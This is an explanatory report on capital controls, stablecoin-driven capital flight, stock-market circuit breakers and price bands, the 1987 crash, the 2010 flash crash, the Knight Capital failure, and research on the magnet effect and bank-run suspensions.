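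Controls are difficult to remove because the owners of the money they hold back still want to move it out. Baldursson and Portes explain in *Capital Controls and the Resolution of Failed Cross-Border Banks* that much of this money in Iceland belonged to foreign creditors of the failed banks. They argue that even if the controls did harm, removing them before settling these claims could have caused a currency crisis that did far more. An article on VoxEU is more critical, pointing to a collapse in Icelandic investment. It argues that controls signal that the government has lost control of the economy, which makes people more eager to take their money out. But investment usually collapses after a country's banks fail, with or without controls, so the fall alone doesn't show how much harm the controls did.

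Investors punished some of these countries, but not for long. MSCI, whose share indexes many funds follow, removed Malaysia in 1998 and readmitted it in 2000. No Icelandic bank sold bonds abroad after the crisis until February 2013, when one borrowed about $90 million in Norway at 5 percentage points above the Norwegian market rate. Yet all four governments borrowed from foreign investors again within three years, Cyprus and Greece while some of their controls were still in force. Greece paid slightly less in 2017 than the 4.95 per cent it had paid for a similar bond in 2014, before it had controls, although euro-area interest rates had fallen in between.

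It is hard to say how much of the extra interest was due to the controls. Lenders also worried about failed banks, large debts and, in Greece, a default on private bondholders in 2012, while IMF and European rescue loans pushed borrowing costs down. Still, the four cases suggest that a government that stops money from leaving in an emergency can expect to pay higher interest for a few years without permanently losing access to foreign money.

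### Stablecoins as a faster way out

Stablecoins let people move money out of a country even when banks are closed. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Anyone can send one across a border, and it usually arrives within seconds or minutes. In 2025 the BIS and the IMF warned that dollar stablecoins could weaken capital controls and speed up capital flight from countries with weaker currencies.

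Before making the fast transfer, someone who wants to move money out must buy stablecoins with local currency. The seller then holds that currency, so the central bank's reserves need not fall at all. Suppose people want to buy $1 billion of stablecoins in a day, but sellers will part with only $200 million at the official exchange rate of 10 to the dollar. The price has to rise, perhaps to 13, until fewer people want to buy or more want to sell. Buyers then pay 30 per cent more than the official rate, much as people selling króna outside Iceland had to accept a worse rate than the official one.

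Reserves come under pressure when the people who sell stablecoins buy dollars from the central bank to replace the ones they sold, or when exporters stop bringing home the dollars they earn. An exporter who receives $10 million in stablecoins and keeps it abroad deprives the country of $10 million, even though no money has left. Governments can restrict the local exchanges that sell stablecoins and the bank transfers that pay for them. The issuers of the largest stablecoins can also freeze tokens in a particular account, but a government would need an issuer in another country to cooperate.

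An AI agent could watch a country's reserves, buy stablecoins as soon as the reserves began to fall, and move into another currency minutes later. But there is no known case of AI agents driving capital flight from a country, through stablecoins or otherwise. The flash events involved conventional trading programs and preset orders, and the sellers in the gilt crisis were funds run by people.

The more immediate problem for governments may be when to announce controls. Iceland presented its plans after the markets had closed. Cyprus acted at the start of a long weekend, and Greece announced on a Sunday that its banks would not open the next morning. Each government used the closed hours to act before most people could move their money. Stablecoins trade all weekend, so software that expected an announcement on Sunday could start buying them on Saturday.

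## How do trading halts work, and what are they for?

American stock exchanges publish in advance the exact fall in prices that will halt trading, whereas a government that plans to stop money leaving the country usually keeps its plans secret. The exchanges adopted such rules after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, fell by 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987.

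### The crash of 1987 and the Brady report

President Reagan asked a group led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady to find out what had happened. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) traced the first falls, a few days earlier, to a bad trade figure and a tax proposal that hurt the shares of takeover targets. A strategy called portfolio insurance then made things worse. The further prices fell, the more shares, or futures contracts tied to a share index, the institutions using it had to sell, whatever price they got. Other traders anticipated these sales and sold first. In four trading days American shares lost about $1 trillion in value, although only 3 per cent of them changed hands.

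The task force gave three reasons for halts. First, a halt gives traders time to settle what they owe and check that everyone is solvent. On 20 October, some clearing houses, which collect money from losing traders to pay the winners, were late with payments, and rumours that they might fail made lenders nervous. Second, a halt gives people time to judge prices and lets the exchange announce how far sell orders outnumber buy orders, which may attract bargain hunters. Third, halts counter an "illusion of liquidity". Each portfolio insurer assumed that it could sell quickly near the current price, but they could not all do so at once. Investors are less likely to rely on such a strategy if the rules allow the market to close.

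The task force acknowledged that halts can trap people who want to sell, but argued that trading in a violent market stops even without a formal halt. In October 1987, order systems clogged, communication lines jammed and some dealers became hard to reach. The task force also wanted linked markets to halt at the same time. When traders who bought cheap futures and sold the matching shares could no longer use the New York Stock Exchange's electronic order system, the futures market lost badly needed buyers. Futures then fell well below share prices, which pulled shares down further.

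The head of the New York exchange backed much of the panel's analysis of the crash but did not endorse more circuit breakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel's Crash Analysis*. Exchanges still introduced circuit breakers in October 1988, halting trading for one hour if the Dow fell by 250 points and for two hours if it fell by 400.

### The American rules today

Setting thresholds in points turned out to be a mistake. A fall of 250 points was about 11 per cent of the Dow just before the 1987 crash. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the lower threshold to 350 points, but shares had risen so much that a fall of only 4.5 per cent set off the first halt. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American share-market regulator, describes how the rules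 then changed. Percentages replaced points in 1998, with the lowest threshold at 10 per cent. In May 2010 the market fell by 9 per cent within a day and rebounded without a halt, so the SEC approved lower thresholds in 2012. The thresholds now use the S&P 500, a broader index than the Dow.

| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Halt if it happens before 3.25 p.m. | Halt if it happens later |
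|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | At least 15 minutes | None |
| 13% (Level 2) | At least 15 minutes | None |
| 20% (Level 3) | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |

Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day. The rules do not set a floor under prices. A notice about one exchange's version of the rules (Federal Register, 2011) describes market-wide halts as a "speed bump" that leaves the market free to reach a new level.

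Individual shares have their own system, called limit up-limit down. It calculates a reference price, usually the average over the past five minutes, and blocks trades outside a band around it.

| Share's previous closing price | Large companies and some funds | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% either way | 10% either way |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

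The bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day, except for shares in the right-hand column priced above $3. Suppose a large company's reference price is $40, so its shares can trade only between $38 and $42. If the lowest asking price is $38, buyers have 15 seconds to buy the shares offered at that price. If they don't, trading in the company's shares pauses for five minutes.

### A halt from trigger to reopening

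The S&P 500 reached the 7 per cent threshold on four days in March 2020, including 12 March. Anyone could calculate that morning's trigger from the previous close, and Newsquawk's *Circuit Breakers [12th March]* (2020) listed it as 2,549.48. While the share market was shut overnight, futures on the index could not trade below 2,601, a limit of 5 per cent.

As the fall approached 7 per cent, the New York exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses. The index reached the trigger about five minutes after the market opened. Exchanges then sent out halt messages, and trading stopped in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 options. Some options and futures still traded for a short time after the halts began, and exchanges cancelled about 5,000 late options trades over the four days.

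During a halt, traders can still enter, change and cancel orders. Each share then reopens with an auction, which finds the single price at which the most shares can trade. In this made-up example, that price is $95:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $94 | 1,200 | 500 | 500 |
| $95 | 700 | 900 | 700 |
| $96 | 300 | 900 | 300 |

Everyone trades at $95, including a seller who would have accepted less. In March 2020, all shares in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and everything else within 30. A "15-minute" halt could therefore prevent an investor from trading a smaller company's shares for up to 45 minutes.

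During the American trading day, S&P 500 futures stop trading when the share market halts. After March 2020 the futures exchanges widened their overnight limit from 5 to 7 per cent, to match Level 1, and had index futures resume five minutes before the share halt ends. Traders can then see a current price for the whole market before the auctions.

European Union law requires trading venues to be able to halt or limit trading after a sharp move, but each venue sets its own thresholds, and no index triggers a halt across the continent. Xetra, the main German share-trading system, checks the price of every potential trade against one range around the last traded price and another around the last auction price. If the price would fall outside either range, Xetra stops normal trading in that share and holds a short auction. The auction ends at a random moment, which makes it harder to manipulate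 the price with a last-second order. A halt on one venue does not automatically stop trading in the same share on others.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

America's single-share bands were a response to a crash that lasted less than half an hour. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints their summary.

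Share indexes were already down by more than 4 per cent that afternoon because of worries about European debt. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once spent more than five hours selling that many contracts.

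High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts, then sold to reduce their holdings, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume without adding buyers who would keep the contracts, and the fund's program sold faster as volume rose. If trading increases from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, a program set to sell 9 per cent of the volume increases its sales from 900 to 4,500 a minute, even if the extra trades are the same contracts going back and forth.

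By 28 seconds past 2.45 p.m., the futures had fallen by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their morning level. According to CME Group, which runs the Chicago futures exchange, the last six points of the fall took five milliseconds, as stop-loss orders for about 400 contracts executed. This activated a control called Stop Logic, which paused trading for five seconds. The futures reopened slightly higher, at 1,056.75, and reached 1,097 within three minutes.

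CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders a chance to supply the missing orders. The timing fits that explanation. The fund's program kept selling until about 2.51 p.m. as prices rose, so the recovery did not depend on the largest seller stopping. But the exchange was assessing its own safeguard, and nobody knows what would have happened without the pause.

The futures began to recover after a pause that applied to everyone, but many individual shares kept falling. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that switched off automatically after large price moves. Their staff then had to check whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would cancel trades, and whether some disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about. Each firm had good reason to pause, but their separate pauses helped to leave the share market without buyers. Some sell orders met only "stub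 quotes", placeholder bids as low as a penny that firms posted to meet a duty to quote prices at all times. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any covered share that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. The SEC banned stub quotes that November. Today's price bands began to replace the five-minute halts in 2013. They prevent trades at absurd prices, and a share need not pause if buyers return within 15 seconds.

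### Limits and kill switches inside firms

A firm's own controls can stop a bad order before it reaches an exchange. Pre-trade limits reject an order that is too large, is priced far from the market or would take the firm over its credit limit. A kill switch cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. Since 2011, American brokers with direct access to an exchange have had to use pre-trade limits.

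Weak controls of this kind cost Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, over $460 million on 1 August 2012. Its technicians had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders. On the eighth, the new orders activated an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program was meant to keep trading until a counter showed that a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in its system in 2005, so the program did not stop. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 shares. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

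The account that collected these trades had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them. A kill switch could have stopped the losses before anyone found the cause. A market-wide halt would not have helped, because Knight was buying some shares and selling others, so the index barely moved. A few days later, investors rescued the firm with $400 million in exchange for most of the company.

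Pre-trade limits can also block part of a mistake and let the rest through. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell gradually through the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

Kill switches also have drawbacks. They leave a firm holding whatever it has already bought, and if the firm is a dealer, they remove its buy orders from the market when others may need them most.

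### Why stopping a market might help or harm

A halt prevents trades that both sides want, so economists have had to explain how it could help a market. *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam's review for the British government, describes an explanation that Greenwald and Stein published in 1991. They argued that when prices move quickly, well-informed buyers can't be sure what price they will pay, so they stay away just when they are needed.

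A standard formula for a cautious buyer shows how strong this effect could be. She buys

x = (v − p) / (a(σ² + τ²))

shares, where v is what she expects a share to be worth, p is the price she expects to pay, and a measures her dislike of risk. σ² is her uncertainty about the share's value and τ² her uncertainty about the price she will get. Suppose v is $100, p is $95 and σ² is 25. If τ² rises from 0 to 75 because the market is moving fast, she buys a quarter as many shares, although the bargain looks just as good on average. As other buyers also hold back, the price falls further and becomes harder to predict. A halt collects orders and shows everyone the likely reopening price, which reduces τ². She could instead set a maximum price, but then someone might sell to her after bad news, before she had time to cancel.

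Kodres and O'Brien made a related case for price limits in 1994. In their model, prices can move between a trader's decision and the trade, and limits can make all traders better off by insuring them against the largest moves. Subrahmanyam adds that a halt gives investors who have borrowed to buy shares more time to meet their lenders' demands for cash. Without that time, brokers may sell the shares to protect themselves, which lowers prices and leads to more demands for cash.

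In Subrahmanyam's own 1994 model, however, traders who fear that a halt will trap them sell earlier, which drives the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

For example, suppose a fund must sell ten blocks of shares today. Selling x blocks at once costs it x² thousand dollars in worse prices, so it would pay $100,000 to sell everything now but only $50,000 to sell five blocks now and five later. If a halt stops the later sale, the fund misses a deadline and loses $225,000 on those five blocks. If the probability of a halt is p, the expected cost of waiting, in thousands of dollars, is

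25 + 25(1 − p) + 225p = 50 + 200p.

Once p is above 25 per cent, the fund does better by selling everything now. Its selling pushes the price closer to the threshold, so the next seller faces a higher chance of a halt, much as each withdrawal from a weak bank gives other depositors more reason to leave. Subrahmanyam argues that if the halt covers only one market, traders will move to a substitute and make that market more volatile instead.

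He also cites a broader objection from Eugene Fama, who argued in 1989 that large price moves do no harm if they reflect real changes in what companies are worth. In that case, a limit only delays the price from reaching the right level. These arguments can all apply to the same halt, since sellers may rush to trade before it, buyers may return during it, and the price may still end up where it was heading.

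### What machines still need a halt for

Software needs a much shorter pause than the Brady task force had in mind. In 2010, a five-second pause was long enough for many programs to send new orders. The people responsible for those programs still need minutes to check whether prices are real and to find a fault like Knight's. A halt also helps if software is selling because of a fake story, since it gives the company time to write a denial. But extra time does little to correct AI agents that share a mistake from the same underlying model, unless they get new information or a person intervenes.

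Automation does less to shorten the search for cash. In the British bond crisis of 2022, for example, faster trading software would not have sped up the pension trustees' approvals. A trading halt helps borrowers find cash only if their lenders' deadlines fall after the market reopens.

Batching orders into an auction may matter more for machines than it did for people. In normal trading, a program that is a millisecond faster than its rivals can take the best price first. In an auction, everyone who trades gets the same price, so a program loses nothing by spending a few more seconds checking the news. This removes the race during the halt, but programs can still race to sell before it starts.

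Software could make that earlier race worse. A program can calculate the chance of a halt many times a second and sell everything once that chance makes waiting too expensive, which happens at 25 per cent in the example. People make that decision at different times, which spreads out their sales, but funds that use similar software might all sell at once. An exchange could make the calculation harder by keeping its exact thresholds secret, as some European venues do, but investors would then know less about when they might be unable to sell.

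## Do trading halts calm markets?

Trading halts seem to help prices reach a sensible level once trading resumes, but there is little good evidence that they calm markets, and one badly designed halt probably sped up a fall. Researchers have few market-wide halts to study. Between 1988 and the end of 2020, the American market-wide rule stopped trading on only five days, and China withdrew its version after four days. Pauses in individual shares are much more common, with more than a thousand on one morning in 2015.

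### More than a thousand pauses in one morning

On Monday 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds 1,278 times, compared with 39 on a typical day. Share prices had fallen sharply abroad overnight, and investors placed many sell orders when the market opened at 9.30 a.m. In a review of the morning for the New York Stock Exchange, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) counted 1,061 of the pauses in exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. However, the SEC found that 80 per cent of these products did not pause at all, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

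A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because, when the fund is cheaper than the shares it holds, traders buy the fund and sell the shares at the same time. That morning, exchanges had paused many of the shares or not yet opened them, so traders could not sell them and struggled to work out what the fund was worth. Some dealers' programs probably treated the strange prices as data errors and shut down. In the opening minutes, the volume of orders near the current price in funds was more than 90 per cent below normal, according to the SEC staff summary reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

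Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the pauses to a surge in trading and a retreat by the firms that usually supply orders, so the pauses did not start the trouble. A large fund of Nasdaq shares also traded well below the value of its holdings, although all of those shares had opened on time.

But the pauses slowed the recovery. The price bands are twice as wide as usual for the first 15 minutes of the day, so a large fund could fall from $100 to $90 without a pause. After 9.45 it could rise only about 5 per cent before a pause of at least five minutes, so a quick recovery would stop at $94.50 and again at $99.23. More than 60 per cent of the day's pauses followed price rises, and 79 funds on the NYSE Arca exchange paused at least five times each. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports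 that the SEC's staff also blamed the exchange's narrow limits on reopening prices.

The market-wide halt never came because the S&P 500 was calculated using Friday's closing prices for shares that the New York exchange had not yet opened. Officially, the index fell by only 5.2 per cent. At live prices the same shares were down by 8 per cent, beyond the 7 per cent threshold for a halt. Even though trading never stopped across the market, some dealers bought less than they wanted to because they feared a halt could leave them stuck with whatever they had just bought.

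### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced its market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both thresholds on the first afternoon, the second about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January trading stopped 12 minutes after the market opened and ended for the day about three minutes after it resumed, for a total of roughly 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

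These timings suggest that investors rushed to sell before the market closed. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and found that the halts failed to stabilise prices, increased volatility and made prices slower to adjust to news.

The breaker gave investors one reason to sell, but they were also worried about weak factory figures, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The Shanghai market fell by more than 5 per cent on 11 January and by more than 6 per cent on 26 January, when no breaker was in force. The breaker probably made the falls of 4 and 7 January faster, but Chinese shares might well have fallen that month without it.

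### The four halts of March 2020

The American market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in ten days as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. The times and prices below come from the exchanges' own review, the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500's lowest point that day | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
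| 9 March | 9.34.13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35.44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30.01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12.56.17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

*Changes from the previous day's close.*

The halts did not stop the market from falling, since the index went lower after every one. The MWCB Working Group studied whether trading became steadier, by measuring how far the midpoint between each share's best buying and selling prices moved from one second to the next. These movements were unusually large before the halts and shrank soon after trading resumed, so the group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Its members were the exchanges that run the halts, with advisers from large trading firms and fund managers.

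Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, is less convinced. He told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that he saw no obvious signs of malfunction as the index approached the threshold, and that the market "probably would have been fine without the trading halts". The pandemic was genuine bad news about companies' value, so prices had to fall.

### Why prices might fall faster near a threshold

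In Subrahmanyam's early model of the magnet effect, traders hurry to sell before a halt because they have sales to finish. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), which presents the leading model of the effect, finds that investors with borrowed money have a reason to hurry even without such a deadline.

In the model, optimists borrow from pessimists to buy extra shares. While the market is open, the optimists can limit their losses by selling as prices fall. They can't sell during a halt, so a large enough fall could leave them unable to repay. Before trading stops, they therefore want to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money. The only buyers are the pessimists, who demand a lower price.

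A simplified example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose optimists think a share is worth $100 and pessimists think it is worth $90. In normal trading the price is roughly an average of the two, weighted by each group's wealth. If the optimists own 90 per cent of the wealth, the price is $99. When a halt begins it drops to $90, because the pessimists have to be willing to hold the shares that the optimists can no longer afford to borrow for. If q is the probability that a halt is about to happen, the price beforehand is about

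99(1 − q) + 90q = 99 − 9q.

Suppose bad news lowers everyone's valuation by $1 and also makes a halt more likely. When the price is far from the threshold, the probability of a halt, q, might rise by one percentage point, and the price falls by $1.09. When it is close, q might rise by ten points, and the price falls by $1.90, which moves it even closer to the threshold.

In an early version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that the effect is stronger when pessimists hold little of the wealth. If pessimists owned half the wealth in the example, the normal price would be $95, and it could fall only $5 when the halt began. A market where most investors are confident and many have borrowed is therefore the most exposed. In the model, a halt can still make investors better off overall if it prevents enough misguided speculation.

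### Does the magnet effect appear in real markets?

Market-wide halts are too rare for a direct test of the model, so Chen and colleagues studied how traders behave when a halt is only a possibility. They used trades in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020, and calculated how far the market was from the nearest threshold for a halt at each moment. As that distance shrank, trading and volatility increased, and sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises. Volatility also rose faster as the distance approached zero, as the model predicts.

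But falling markets usually become more volatile even without a circuit breaker. The best evidence would come from the last percentage point or so before a threshold, but the market has come that close on very few days. The MWCB Working Group notes that from 2013 until its report in 2021, the S&P 500 fell by at least 6 per cent on only five days, all in March 2020.

Three of the four halts that month are also poor tests, because futures had already fallen to their overnight limit before the market opened and the index then crossed the threshold in less than six minutes. On 16 March it took about one second, which left traders little time to sell before the halt. The fall on 18 March is more informative because it lasted about two hours. Shortly before that halt, the amounts on offer at the best prices were similar to January's for most groups of shares, so buyers do not seem to have pulled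 out.

The Working Group also argues that there was no magnet effect because the index fell well past 7 per cent and then stopped short of 13. This is less convincing, because the magnet effect is a rush before a halt, and prices can fall further afterwards for other reasons. The WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found better evidence that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that prices had fallen faster as they neared the threshold.

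Studies of other markets disagree too. *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, economist Lucy Ackert's review for the Government Office for Science, cites evidence of a magnet effect from price limits in Taiwan and Egypt, but none in Spanish shares, Japanese share futures or American bond futures. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) also reports no consensus. Even within China, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading cooled as individual shares approached their daily limits, whereas prices fell rapidly towards the index breaker's threshold in 2016. This may be because a share at its limit can still trade if someone wants to buy it, while a market-wide halt prevents anyone from selling.

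### Volatility, liquidity and price accuracy

People who say that a halt "worked" may mean that prices moved less afterwards, that trading became easier and cheaper, or that prices moved closer to what the shares were worth. A halt can improve one of these and worsen another.

Hautsch and Horvath studied the effects of trading pauses in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), using Nasdaq's records of orders in individual shares. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change around a pause with the change around similar events without one. For example, if the gap between buying and selling prices widens by 8 cents around a pause and by 5 cents around a similar price move without one, the method attributes 3 cents to the pause. They found that pauses made prices more accurate but also more volatile, and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. Traders also behaved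 differently when they expected a pause.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used the same method to study the March 2020 halts. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased right after each reopening, but so did trading, and investors bought the shares that had fallen most. The paper concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market. WFE also found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts, though Investment Executive reports that the WFE study also found wider gaps between buying and selling prices.

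| Study | Halts | Volatility afterwards | Ease of trading | Price accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hautsch and Horvath | Single shares on Nasdaq | Higher | Wider price gap | Better |
| *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* | March 2020 | Higher at first | Wider price gap, more trading | – |
| WFE | March 2020 | Returns stabilised | Wider price gap | Better |
| MWCB Working Group | March 2020 | Soon fell | Normal volume in opening and reopening auctions combined | – |
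| Wang and colleagues | China, January 2016 | Higher | – | Slower to reflect news |

The results for March 2020 conflict less than they seem to, because prices can jump around just after a halt, while traders are still finding out what others will pay, and settle down soon afterwards. The most consistent finding outside China is that halts make prices more accurate, although price bands may help less. SEC economists found that the number of trades cancelled as clear errors did not fall when bands replaced the earlier five-minute pauses.

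Nobody can observe what the market would have done without the halt, which is a problem for all of these studies. A halt comes when volatility is at its peak, and volatility usually declines from there anyway, so the market might have calmed just as much without it. When only some shares are halted, researchers can compare them with shares that kept trading, but a market-wide halt leaves no shares for comparison.

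Evidence that halts cause harm has the same problem. An assessment published by the SEC found that trading conditions worsened around price-band events about as much as they did around other large price moves. Conditions might have worsened anyway, or traders might have withdrawn because they expected a pause, and the data were not enough to tell which.

Laboratory markets avoid this problem because researchers can run them with and without halts. Ackert describes two such experiments she ran with Church and Jayaraman. In the first, some participants had private information about what the asset was worth. Participants traded faster when a halt was near, but prices ended up about as accurate with halts as without them. In the second, nobody had private information, though participants could not be sure of that. They did not trade faster before a halt, but temporary halts moved prices further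 from the asset's true value. Traders on an exchange can enter orders during a halt, but participants could not, so the experiment left out the reopening auction, which may be the most useful part of a real halt.

### Where to set the threshold, and how long to stop

Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, treat a downward spiral in share prices as a kind of run and use their model to work out how to design a trading halt. They find that in some conditions a market is better off without a halt.

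Chen's main advice is to set the threshold according to how much prices normally move. A 5 per cent fall is exceptional if prices typically move 1 per cent a day, but if they typically move 2.5 per cent, it is only twice that, and investors will often have reason to worry about a halt. Prices are normally more volatile in China than in the United States, so he thinks China should have chosen a wider threshold, but it chose a tighter one.

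The distance between the two thresholds also matters. After the first American halt, on 27 October 1997, trading resumed at 3.06 p.m. Within 24 minutes the market reached the second threshold, a fall of about 7 per cent, and closed early. The exchanges and the SEC later thought having the thresholds so close together, and the threat of an early close, may have added to the selling. China's thresholds in 2016 were even closer together. The current American thresholds are six percentage points apart, and on 16 March 2020 the market fell more than five percentage points beyond the first without reaching the second.

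Investors probably fear a long halt more than a short one. An investor with borrowed money risks more if she can't trade until the next day than if she can't trade for 15 minutes, so the prospect of a full closure should cause a bigger rush to trade beforehand. The MWCB Working Group declined to say whether the American 20 per cent threshold, which closes the market for the day, has a magnet effect, because the market has never come close to it under the current rules.

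A pause can also be too short. In 2015, many funds reopened before enough buyers had arrived, then paused again. One trader told Wilson and colleagues that the market needed "not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt". American exchanges have since moved in that direction. Under a change described in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2017), a share stays paused until its main exchange has reopened it.

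Besides keeping thresholds secret, exchanges could base the trigger on something other than price. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, found that halts triggered by high volatility raised volatility beforehand less than halts triggered by price did. Chen wants regulators to look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly. After 24 August 2015, staff at the fund manager BlackRock proposed halting the whole market when many individual securities have paused (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015, *US Equity Market Structure*). Such a rule could have stopped trading that morning even though the official index stayed above its threshold. But traders might try to anticipate these triggers too.

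### If trading programs learn to expect halts

None of these studies tested AI traders that learn to anticipate halts, so the likely effect of such traders can only be inferred. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated artificial traders and found that halts and price limits worked about equally well with the same settings. But the simulated price falls came from mistaken orders, and the paper acknowledges that traders might rush to sell before an index-wide halt.

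A program that tried to learn from real market-wide halts would have very few examples. Of the five days in March 2020 when the S&P 500 fell by at least 6 per cent, four had a halt. If the program simply used that frequency, it would estimate an 80 per cent chance of a halt whenever the index was down by 6 per cent. The fund in the earlier example did better to sell everything once that chance passed 25 per cent, so it would sell at once, as would every other fund whose program had learned from the same five days.

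Programs might then start selling earlier and earlier. If most of them sell when the index is down by 6 per cent, one that sells at 5.9 per cent gets a better price, so the others have a reason to sell earlier too. Losses from false alarms would limit this. On 11 March 2020 the index fell by 6.07 per cent and no further, so a program that sold then would have accepted a poor price to avoid a halt that never came. But a program that has been trapped in a halt might overreact for a long time, as the Q-learning investors in the ECB experiment did after a run of bad luck.

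Learning could also weaken the magnet effect. After the halts of March 2020, more shares hit the upper price band than the lower one, because many prices initially rebounded. A program that learned this pattern might buy just before a halt, when others were selling too cheaply. But its owner would have to be able to hold the shares until trading resumed. A fund that had borrowed heavily might have to sell instead, even if its program predicted the rebound correctly.

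## Can withdrawals be paused without setting off a run?

Depositors who expect their bank to stop paying hurry to withdraw their money first. Economists call the result a pre-emptive run. Traders who expect a halt hurry for the same reason, which produces the magnet effect in share markets. Yet in the simplest theory of bank runs, a pause on withdrawals, or gate, prevents the run altogether. Whether a gate prevents a run or causes one depends largely on whether depositors can wait and will be repaid in full. Those who may need the money next week, or who suspect that the bank's assets are losing value, have reason to rush.

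### Why a promised suspension can work

Diamond and Dybvig show that a bank can choose its stopping point from a range. Let t be the fraction of depositors who truly need cash, r₁ the payment to anyone who leaves early, and R the return on assets held to the end. The bank prevents a run if it promises to stop paying at some point between

t and (R − r₁) / (r₁(R − 1)).

In Diamond's example, where 25 of 100 depositors need cash, r₁ is 1.28 and R is 2, the bank can suspend withdrawals at any point from 25 to 56. If it stops paying after 25, everyone else later gets 1.813. If it stops after 56, the others later get 1.287, slightly more than the 1.28 they could have got by withdrawing early. A depositor who can wait therefore does better by waiting, even if she thinks everyone else has panicked.

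Now suppose the number of people who need cash varies from year to year and can reach 65. No stopping point then protects both the people who need cash and those who can wait. If 65 people need their money and the bank stops after 56 withdrawals, it turns away nine of them. Stopping after 65 leaves only 0.96 for each person who waits, which gives those people a reason to join the queue.

### Authorities who freeze too late

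Even when everyone knows how many people need cash, the authorities may not carry out their threat to freeze withdrawals. *Bank Runs and Institutions* (Ennis and Keister, 2007) examines what a well-meaning authority would do once a run had started. Suppose all 100 of Diamond's depositors queue in random order. After 25 payments, only about six of the 25 people who need cash have been paid. A freeze then would save the bank but leave about 19 people without money for rent or wages, so the authority is tempted to allow more withdrawals.

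After 56 payments, about 11 of those people are still waiting. If the authority gives in and keeps paying until 60 people have withdrawn, each of the remaining 40 gets 1.16. A depositor who foresees this delay should join the run, even though she would have stayed if she had expected a prompt freeze. Ennis and Keister compare the problem to flood control, where a government may say it will not protect houses on a flood plain, then change its mind once people live there.

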